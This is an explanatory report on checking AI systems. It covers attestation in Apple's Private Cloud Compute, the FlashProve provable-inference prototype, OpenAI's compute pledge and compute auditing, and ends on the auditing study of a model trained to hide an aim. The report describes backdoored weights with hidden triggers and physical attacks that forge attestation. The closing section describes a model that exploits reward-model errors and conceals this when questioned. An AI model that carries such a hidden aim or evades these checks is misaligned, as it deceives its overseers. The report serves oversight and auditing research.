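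Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for reported flaws on February 1, 2026, because the project was getting so many AI-generated reports of invented flaws. The reports then became much better, but they kept coming. He says each takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. Many describe a real bug that is not a security problem, or one that somebody else has already reported using the same tools. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

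One response is to do more of the checking before maintainers see a report. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But this checking also takes people, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human validation as the company's bottleneck. It offers to send findings straight to projects that sign up, which moves some of the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck says that curl decided 19 of 34 published reports from the service were not vulnerabilities.

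AI can also write patches, but someone still has to review them. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study whose main result was that half of the AI patches didn't work.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers less time to fix serious flaws, cutting the period before the company publishes them from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reasons that other models will increasingly find the flaws that one model can find, so those flaws no longer stay secret for three months. The company acknowledges the extra pressure on maintainers and promises to include a patch where it can. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, notes that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep. The extra pressure could also create a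 security risk, because a tired volunteer with a growing backlog might welcome help from a capable stranger.

### How much of this applies to AI systems

AI systems contain a lot of ordinary code, such as the software that trains a model, filters its answers and runs it on a server. People and AI reviewers can inspect that code as they would xz. The model's weights are more like Jia Tan's test files, which were public but unintelligible to a reader.

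Freund traced the problem to specific instructions, the change that added them, and the account that made the change. Someone who notices odd behavior in a model with public weights can't trace it the same way. Comparing the weights with an earlier version may show that billions of numbers have changed, but not what the changes do. The training data and intermediate versions would help, if the developer published them.

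A hidden behavior in a language model might also lack the clue that exposed the xz backdoor. That backdoor did extra work at every login, which caused a half-second delay. A language model does about the same amount of calculation for each word whether or not its training has given it a hidden behavior, so there would be no such delay to notice. The behavior would also be harder to remove. Collin could delete the malicious files, but a developer cannot delete one learned behavior from the weights and be sure that it is gone.

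The weights an AI system runs on can differ from the published weights, much as the xz package differed from its public source. Anyone who has both sets of weights can compare their hashes in minutes. Customers of an online service never receive the file that the server is using, so they need some other proof of what it runs. Apple has tried to provide such proof with attestation and a transparency log.

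## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which software is running

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device sends these requests to a server, where the model has to read them unencrypted. The security company Trail of Bits explains in *PCC* (2024) that homomorphic encryption, which would let the server calculate with data it can't read, does not yet scale to large language models. To assure users that the server would not keep or leak their data, Apple designed the service so that the user's device checks which software a server has loaded before sending it anything the server can read.

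### Hashes, a public log and signed statements

The check relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files and used as fingerprints. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

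Before Apple puts new server software into use, it hashes the software image (the complete package that a server will load) and enters the hash in a transparency log, a public record that Apple can add to but can't silently change. The operator of such a log usually builds a tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. Changing an old entry would change the top hash, so anyone who had kept the earlier one could prove that someone had rewritten the record. Apple also promised to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can inspect the software.

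Users also need evidence of what software a particular server has loaded. Attestation, a statement signed by the server's hardware, provides it. As the machine starts up, each stage hashes the next before running it, and a security chip signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. An operator who changes the software can't easily make the chip sign a false hash.

### One request, and one changed line

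When someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long e-mail thread and the model on the phone isn't good enough, the phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address. Without it, an attacker who had taken over one server could try to steer a chosen person's requests to that server.

The phone receives attestations from several servers. For each one, it checks that the hardware's signature is valid and that the hash appears in the log. It then encrypts the e-mails with a one-time key and encrypts that key only for the servers that passed, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. The machines that relay the message can't read it. One approved server decrypts the key, runs the model, sends back an encrypted summary and deletes the e-mails.

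Suppose an Apple engineer adds a line to the server software that saves a copy of every request. This gives the software image a new hash. If the image lacks Apple's signature, the server won't load it. If Apple signs the image but doesn't log it, the server starts normally and its chip reports the new hash. The phone can't find that hash in the log, so it doesn't encrypt the key for that server, and the server never receives anything it can read.

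Apple could also log the new image. The phone would then accept it, because the phone only checks for a match and can't analyze what the code does. But Apple would have put the evidence on public record, and a researcher could find the extra line once Apple published the image. By then the server might have been copying people's e-mails for three months, so the log deters this kind of change but doesn't prevent it. The protection against later code changes still goes well beyond a privacy policy, and Simon Willison considered it the most impressive part of the design in a 2024 note.

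The researcher would have a hard time finding the line, though. The images contain machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and Apple has published the source code of only some components. The job would be easier if all the source were public and the builds were reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source always gave the same hash (many ordinary builds don't, for trivial reasons such as a compiler that inserts the date). Then a researcher could read the source, compile it, look up the hash in Apple's log, and know that the servers were running the code they had read. For most of Apple's software, researchers have to work backward from the machine code, which is slow and requires a rare skill.

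### What users still have to trust

The proof of which software is running depends on the chip. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that attestation alone gives users too little evidence unless they build and install the whole software stack themselves and the hardware is correct and open to review. iPhone owners cannot build and install the whole stack themselves. In the original version of the service, Apple designed the chip, wrote and signed the server software, and kept the log.

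The phone checks which software Apple's servers are running, but Apple also writes the phone's software. If Apple shipped an update that skipped the check, perhaps because a government had ordered it to, its servers could run any software. Researchers routinely take iPhone updates apart and might well notice the change, but again only afterward.

A thief who stole Apple's key for signing software would still have to get the malicious image into the log, where others could see it. If the thief could also sign log entries, they could show one victim a false version of the log and everyone else the real one. Outsiders can catch this only by comparing the top hashes they have received.

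### What outsiders have found

Days after Apple announced the design, Trail of Bits called it "exceptional" and ahead of most other AI cloud services, though the firm's headline added that it was "not without flaws." In October 2024 Apple announced a detailed security guide and rewards for people who find faults in the service (quoted in Tsai, 2024). The largest reward was $1 million. Apple also released a tool for running the server software on a Mac, so researchers could test it without access to a data center.

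The more worrying results concern other companies' hardware, which Apple began using in 2026 when it extended the service to Google's data centers. The servers there use Intel processors, NVIDIA's AI chips and Google's Titan security chip. The Intel and NVIDIA parts support confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat such protections with less than $1,000 of equipment. In their attack, called TEE.fail, they read the traffic between processor and memory and extracted Intel's attestation keys, which let them forge the signed statements the method depends on. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, points out that NVIDIA does not promise to protect its H100 chip against sophisticated physical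 attacks.

Apple evidently had such attacks in mind, since it says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must trace back to security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who had forged Intel's signature would still need to forge the other vendor's. In this respect, the Google version requires less trust in a single company than the original did. However, Apple still approves all the software, and it said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

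### Similar services

Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025. Its design is close to Apple's, since the app checks a server's attestation against a third-party ledger of approved software. Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025 and gave outsiders less to check. Its servers verify one another against reference values that Google keeps internally, so users have no public log to consult. Google said an external auditor had validated the design, and it promised further steps toward independent verification.

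Anthropic described its own research in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. In its design, a key server checks a machine's attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the attestation is correct. If Anthropic runs the key server, customers have to trust Anthropic's decision, but the company is also exploring key servers managed by other parties. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was also testing private inference.

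Miller also reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which sells only inference on attested hardware. Three providers is a very small sample, and a stolen secret shows that somebody read the prompt but not where they read it. Still, customers had presumably chosen Phala because they expected attestation to stop anyone from reading their prompts.

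### Proving the calculation

A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a certain model produced a certain answer. The proof covers the calculation itself, so nobody has to trust the provider's hardware. The technique dates from the 1980s and lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Fortune (2023) gives the example of an auditor confirming that someone filed a tax return correctly without seeing the figures. For an AI provider, the hidden information is the model's weights, which most leading developers keep secret.

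It may seem strange that a customer could check a calculation without redoing it. An old method for checking matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, shows how this can work. Suppose a provider says that the product of matrices A and B is C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The customer picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. Here Br is (17, 23), and A(Br) and Cr are both (63, 143). If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. A wrong C can pass by chance, but this becomes very unlikely if r comes from a large enough range of numbers. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and the check takes three million.

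In this example the customer sees both matrices. A zero-knowledge system has to hide the weights and cover every step of the model, which makes it far more complicated and requires far more computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

### FlashProve

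On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare presented a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes its two phases. First, the provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment can be used for roughly 16 million requests. Then, for each request, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. The customer needs only the commitment, the input and the reply to check the proof.

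The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word). FlashProve proves only the calculations that took place. It also proves that the model selected the right experts, without revealing which ones.

One H100 chip generated proofs at about 110 tokens per second, though this figure makes the system look a little faster than it is. The fullest account of the technical paper is a Chinese news report, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). According to the report, the chip processed 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 223 seconds, and the 110 counts all of those tokens, including the prompts. In the main test, each proof certified only the first token of the reply. Certifying every token of the reply took no measurably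 longer, and the chip then processed about 39 reply tokens per second.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had also produced a proof for Maverick. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours, and checking the 93.6-gigabyte proof took another 17.7 hours. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, roughly 5,000 times smaller, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. Comparing the two systems' proving times exaggerates the gain in speed, because VerInf ran on a small desktop machine. noze gives figures for two other methods, but warns that such numbers are a poor measure of progress because the hardware and models differ.

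| System | Model | Hardware | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2025 method | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | One processor core | 150 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One desktop machine | About 51 seconds per token |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 53 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 | 110 tokens per second |

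According to noze, by August Attestable had released nothing that would let others repeat its tests. Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so anyone with an H100 and enough memory can try it.

Generating the proofs still took about 72 times as much GPU time as standard software needs to process the same requests, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving every answer would probably be impractical, but random checks might be enough. FlashProve creates the proof after the provider has sent the reply, so a customer could wait for the replies and then demand proofs for a random few. If a provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 50 random checks would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching it. Proving one request in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time. This works only if the customer treats a missing proof as a failed one.

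The delay also means that if an attacker has tampered with a reply, the customer may act on it before the proof reveals the problem.

The prototype cannot yet cover an ordinary chatbot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and many people's prompts are longer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) notes that it also works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and requires the model always to choose its highest-scoring token. Commercial services usually pick tokens partly at random. The customer also needs the exact input to check a proof, so a company that adds hidden instructions to each prompt would have to disclose them, as xAI did with Grok's, or find a way to extend the method.

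The software that checks the proofs also needs checking. Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and its choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security properties, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Two programs can check a reply's proof, a slow one covered by those guarantees and a fast one for daily use, and they agreed on every test. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all describe the same system, and that people still have to compare them by hand.

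Attestation takes much less computation than a FlashProve proof, and it can cover everything a server runs, including the code that is supposed to delete a user's data. A FlashProve proof doesn't show whether the provider kept a copy of the prompt, but it lets a customer check which model answered without having to trust a chip.

### A verified model can still behave badly

Attestation confirms that a machine is running the intended software, but that software may have a flaw or a backdoor. A server that loaded the backdoored version of xz could have produced a valid attestation, with a hash that matched the official package. FlashProve has the same limit. If a trigger sets off a model's hidden behavior, the proof will still be valid, because the committed weights produced that reply.

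Identifying the model is still useful to auditors, because it connects their findings to the service people use. Participants at a meeting on AI verification discussed this use at length, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). An auditor who tested a model in March could publish its fingerprint with the results, and a customer in June could check whether the service still ran the same model. If the fingerprint had changed, the results might no longer apply. The customer would also have to compare the run-time instructions, which the fingerprint does not cover.

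Some of the uses that Anthropic proposes would prove how much work a model did. For example, a developer could show that a particular model had used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a software update and had found none. That would be good evidence of effort, but a weak model could use a million tokens and still miss an obvious flaw.

Regulators could use the same kind of proof if a law required companies to reserve certain chips for serving customers rather than training stronger models. The company would submit proofs of the answers its chips had produced. These would show that the chips had done that work, but could not rule out that the company was training another model at the same time.

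## OpenAI's computing pledge and the problem of checking where resources go

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave an amount, a purpose and a deadline, so the promise was more precise than most of what AI companies say about safety. Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to do most of the work, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had broken its promise.

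### The promise

OpenAI called the new team Superalignment and put it under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. It described the team as its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

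The words "to date" limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike described it the same way in an AXRP interview that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). But the limit was easy to leave out. The South China Morning Post, for example, wrote of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years," which sounds as if chips bought in 2026 would count too.

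### What insiders reported

For the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the Superalignment team's work. All six said the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team of about 25 people still published some research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

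Two former OpenAI employees said similar things under their own names. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." That September, Saunders (2024) testified to the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. The company had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreements. Still, the people who knew how much compute the team had received had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

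### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. That summer, a group of senators asked the company whether it would honor the promise. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asked what steps it would take if it planned to do so and, if not, what percentage it was actually devoting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. OpenAI did not give a current percentage.

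Its letter also said that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company." Altman repeated this in a post on X, which NDTV reproduced, but did not mention that the commitment was limited to compute already secured.

OpenAI had a point about the team, since the announcement did expect many teams to contribute. But the reply also widened the purpose of the compute to "safety efforts," which could include work on current models. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and had explicitly treated the safety of current models as separate work. A filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to make a weapon is a safety effort, but few readers of the original announcement would have counted it toward the promised fifth.

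Outsiders could conclude with some confidence that the Superalignment team had received far less than a fifth of the compute. Six anonymous sources agreed on this, Leike's public statement fit their account, and OpenAI never published a figure that contradicted them. It was much harder to tell whether the company as a whole was breaking its promise, because other teams' work might count and the pledge's four-year period does not end until July 2027.

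### Several budgets in one sentence

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 chips in July 2023. The pledge could have meant 20,000 chips for four years, or a fifth of one year's computing (20,000 chip-years) spread over four years, which comes to 5,000 chips at a time. Someone who had read only Altman's post might expect a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned at any given time.

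| Reading of the promise | Chips at a time | Share of 100,000 chips | Share after the fleet grows to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for four years | 20,000 | 20% | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread over four | 5,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20,000, rising to 200,000 | 20% | 20% |

A tenfold increase in the number of chips is a realistic assumption. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If the number of chips grew at the same rate, it would rise tenfold in a little over two years.

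OpenAI could also have provided most of the computing power at the end. Kahn's source mentioned the possibility of 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the second reading, the company could assign 1,000 chips until July 2026 and 17,000 for the final year and still deliver all 20,000 chip-years, so nobody could show before the final year that it was behind schedule.

A later leak did not settle whether OpenAI kept its pledge, either. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. If OpenAI's fleet had tripled since July 2023, that share would equal 3% to 6% of the original fleet. Ignoring the age of the chips, this would be a clear failure on the first reading of the pledge and roughly on target on the second.

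### What would make an allocation checkable

A percentage of compute is hard to interpret unless the company specifies what it is a percentage of. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system for monitoring its models and said the system used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a trained model). OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute was being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored work used a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would use 2% of the total.

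Dean and Larsen's proposal for public compute reports includes an invented example with the same problem. Their imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on research that improves capabilities, 4% on other research, and 4% on classifiers that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The company could truthfully report its spending on safety as 4% of all compute, about 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute if it counts the classifiers. Anthropic's published figure of about 6% for safety is also a share of research compute, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%.

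The chips also need a common unit, because an old chip may do only a small fraction of the work of a new one. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to NVIDIA H100 equivalents and publish the conversion rates. The published figures would then show that a team with a fifth of the chips, all of them the oldest, has much less than a fifth of the compute.

Defining what counts as safety work is harder, because much of it also makes models more capable or easier to sell. OpenAI's announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a current alignment technique. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. It also made chatbots far more useful. A company that has promised to spend more on safety will be tempted to count such work as safety. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least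 safety-adjacent projects," and an auditor would have trouble deciding whether the safety-adjacent ones should count.

Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield note that an even stricter rule could count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would leave nothing to relabel. They prefer a narrower definition, partly because it lets a company subject to a limit use its remaining compute for safety. Under the strict rules, a company doing valuable work that benefits both safety and capabilities would appear to be doing very little for safety, and might decide to do less of that work.

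An allocation also needs a reporting period that the company can't choose after the fact. A single week, such as the one behind Anthropic's 6%, may not be typical, because a laboratory's use of compute can change a lot as large training runs start and finish. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up about 12% of research compute in the same snapshot. A safety experiment run by an AI agent could presumably count toward both figures, so readers can't add them together. Continuous reports with categories that don't overlap would avoid both problems.

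### Checking the figures against the machines

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, so an auditor can count them, check the invoices and measure the power supply.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say an auditor has to check both that the declared work is what the developer says it is and that there is no undeclared work, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. For the first check, the auditor could rerun a sample of the declared jobs on trusted computers and compare the results. For the second, the auditor could add up the computing that all the declared jobs should have taken and compare it with an estimate from power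 meters. If the records account for 60 million chip-hours and the estimate is 90 million, the developer would have to explain the difference.

Network devices could add evidence by recording the data that chips exchange, and security features in the chips could record what the chips run. Baker and colleagues warn that people could probably get around these technical checks until there is much more research and testing. Measures that rely on staff, such as protected whistleblowing and interviews, could start sooner, but they depend on enough people knowing about a violation and being willing to report it. In OpenAI's case, outsiders learned nearly everything from staff.

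Power readings alone can't be used to distinguish safety experiments from capabilities experiments. Both may train the same kind of model on the same chips and differ only in the data or the researchers' goals. An auditor therefore also needs the workload records, and enough expertise to read the code behind a job and judge its purpose. Dean and Larsen propose that the records link each research job to any other jobs or AI agents it started. Without those links, an auditor could miss that a small job labeled as safety research had launched a large one to train a better model.

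### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means adding up the computing behind a model or an activity under stated rules. The total depends heavily on what is counted. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure was accurate for what it covered, but it left out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model that had served as V3's teacher, and so made V3 look much cheaper than it was.

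The same paper proposes counting all the computing a developer uses to build a model, including data preparation, failed runs and abandoned versions. It criticizes guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for letting developers leave out repeated calculations and discarded versions. Research is harder to assign to a single model, because a technique developed this year may go into five models next year. The paper acknowledges that such gray areas will remain and recommends that companies explain their choices and estimates in an itemized report that an auditor can check.

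Repeated calculations can make even a single training run's computation ambiguous to measure. In a simplified account, training a language model takes one unit of calculation to process some text and two more to work out how to change the weights. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, which can add a fourth unit. A developer could then report three units by counting only the necessary work, or four by counting everything the chips did. Both counts are defensible, but a company could switch between them to make its computing use look larger or smaller.

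If an auditor accepts that a quarter of the chips' work is repetition, a dishonest developer could skip the repetition and secretly use that quarter for something else. The auditor might catch this by rerunning a sample of the job and checking whether the software repeats the calculations. Baker and colleagues outline solutions to accounting problems, including duplicated operations.

A developer may do some of its computing outside its own data centers by renting chips, using another company's model to generate training data, or handing part of the work to a partner. This is one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most. Computing used to serve customers can also contribute to training. In their example, a company later trains on the output of 2% of its compute for customers, and they count that 2% as capabilities work.

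Casper, Bailey and Schreier would let developers exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data, so that safety work does not push them over a regulatory threshold. To claim the exemption, a developer would have to explain in writing why the work does not also improve capabilities. OpenAI could have been asked for the same explanation for every project it counted toward the fifth it had pledged.

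### What companies disclose now

Companies have become less open about compute. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and compute was among the most opaque areas. The two averages are not perfectly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies.

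Outsiders estimate how much computing power AI companies have. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide. Such estimates give a rough total, but they don't show how much of it went to safety.

Estimates for individual models have been less reliable. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to correct an article. The company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not trained with 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

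On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said publicly that estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on social media that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter on the Shortform noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

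About 8,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. That is less than 1% of what a company with a million such chips could compute in a year. Even someone who knew exactly how much compute went into training each released model would therefore learn little about how the company divides its total. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments, unreleased models and perhaps safety research, and Kaplan did not publish that breakdown.

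Kaplan's figures also matter for laws and agreements that rely on compute. A US export rule from January 2025 applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company can build a leading model with less, regulators who watch only the largest training runs will miss some important ones. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which would make this problem worse over time. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the total compute a company uses for experiments may remain informative even after the size of any single run no longer is.

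### Regular reports, secrecy and security

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any plan to slow AI development would need verified reports like the ones Dean and Larsen propose, including plans that do not limit compute directly. For instance, a company might agree to wait before using a new model in its own research. If outsiders could not account for all its chips, it could use the model on chips they were not watching. This is a good argument for a complete account of the chips, but a weaker one for publishing every category.

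Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. Competitors would learn from a sudden rise in training compute that a new model was coming, and the share of compute that goes to customers would help them estimate profit margins. The underlying records are much more sensitive, since they can include research code, datasets and customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose such information or concentrate power among those who run it. Some customers' contracts also forbid the AI company from keeping their conversations, so an auditor would have less evidence that this traffic came from customers.

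Most of these objections concern the records, which the public does not need to see. An auditor could examine them on the company's premises and publish only percentages, an estimate of the error and any remaining discrepancies. The company could delay publication by a month or two to protect its plans. Anthropic published its July snapshot in September. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgment about what to leave out, a problem that also arose when Anthropic redacted evidence from an audit by METR, an independent evaluator. Total Research Transparency would go much further and log all research compute.

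The reports may not be accurate enough to measure small categories of compute use. If the 6% error Dean and Larsen hope to achieve means 6% of total compute, it is larger than the 4% their example company uses for research that does not improve capabilities. The reports could then show fairly reliably that a company had cut capabilities research from 64% to 20%, but not that it had doubled its safety research from 4% to 8%. They would therefore be better for verifying a slowdown than a promise like OpenAI's.

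It also matters which activity gives up the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take extra safety compute from customers or from capabilities research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers, with more taken early on, cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including a limit on how long any new capability can be delayed.

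Dean and Larsen would instead take compute from capabilities research and give most of it to customers, because their main aim is delay. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would postpone an "intelligence explosion," a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI, by about a year. Safety research grows under both this plan and Gan's, so to tell them apart, readers would need the shares for customers and capabilities research as well as the figure for safety spending.

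A company that publishes alone gives information to its competitors and gets none back. OpenAI published its pretraining loss in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with similar information a month later, so voluntary exchanges are possible. But loss curves are probably easier to share than an audited division of compute, and a company that was falling behind could stop sharing at any time. A legal requirement for all the leading developers would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of publishing.

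Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish their reports where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures later. Investors can sue over sufficiently important misleading statements in filings such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned stock listing. Executives who had to include a compute figure in such a filing would have good reason to ask how their staff had calculated it.

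## An experiment on what auditors can find with different access

An auditor can check a company's compute figures against invoices and power meters, but nobody has a comparable record of a language model's aims. Training shapes those aims only indirectly, and a model can behave well in most situations while pursuing an aim its developer never intended. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find such an aim. They trained a model to pursue one and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them what the aim was.

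### Training a model to hide an aim

The aim was to exploit the errors of reward models. Developers who use human feedback can't have people rate millions of answers, so they train a reward model to predict the ratings. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, for example, the language model may learn to pad its answers.

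Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples: a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and a preference for variable names in a style that Python programmers don't normally use.

The training had three stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents that described the 52 errors as facts about reward models. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these errors. In the last stage, it learned not to reveal its aim when questioned. One of the invented errors was that reward models heavily penalize answers that admit to flaws in training, so keeping quiet also served the aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated the three stages on a Llama model from Meta in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

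The researchers left five errors out of the second stage. The model exploited those too, although it had only read about them, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. This aim also made the auditors' job harder, because a team that noticed the chocolate still had to work out why the model added it.

### What the teams had and how they did

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth had black-box access, which let it send requests to the model through an API. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that only some of the teams could use sparse autoencoders, a tool for examining a model's internal activity. Marks told VentureBeat that people spend "a few days" on audits like these.

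All three teams with weights and data found the aim. The fourth did not, despite extensive efforts.

### Searching the data

A semantic search finds passages close in meaning to a query, even if they use different words. An auditor who had noticed chocolate in a soup recipe could search the training data for similar text and find a document explaining that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further searches would turn up the other errors and soon make their common theme obvious.

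This worked so well partly because the training data explicitly described the errors. If a model learned an aim by trial and error during reinforcement learning, its training data might not mention that aim.

### Questioning the model

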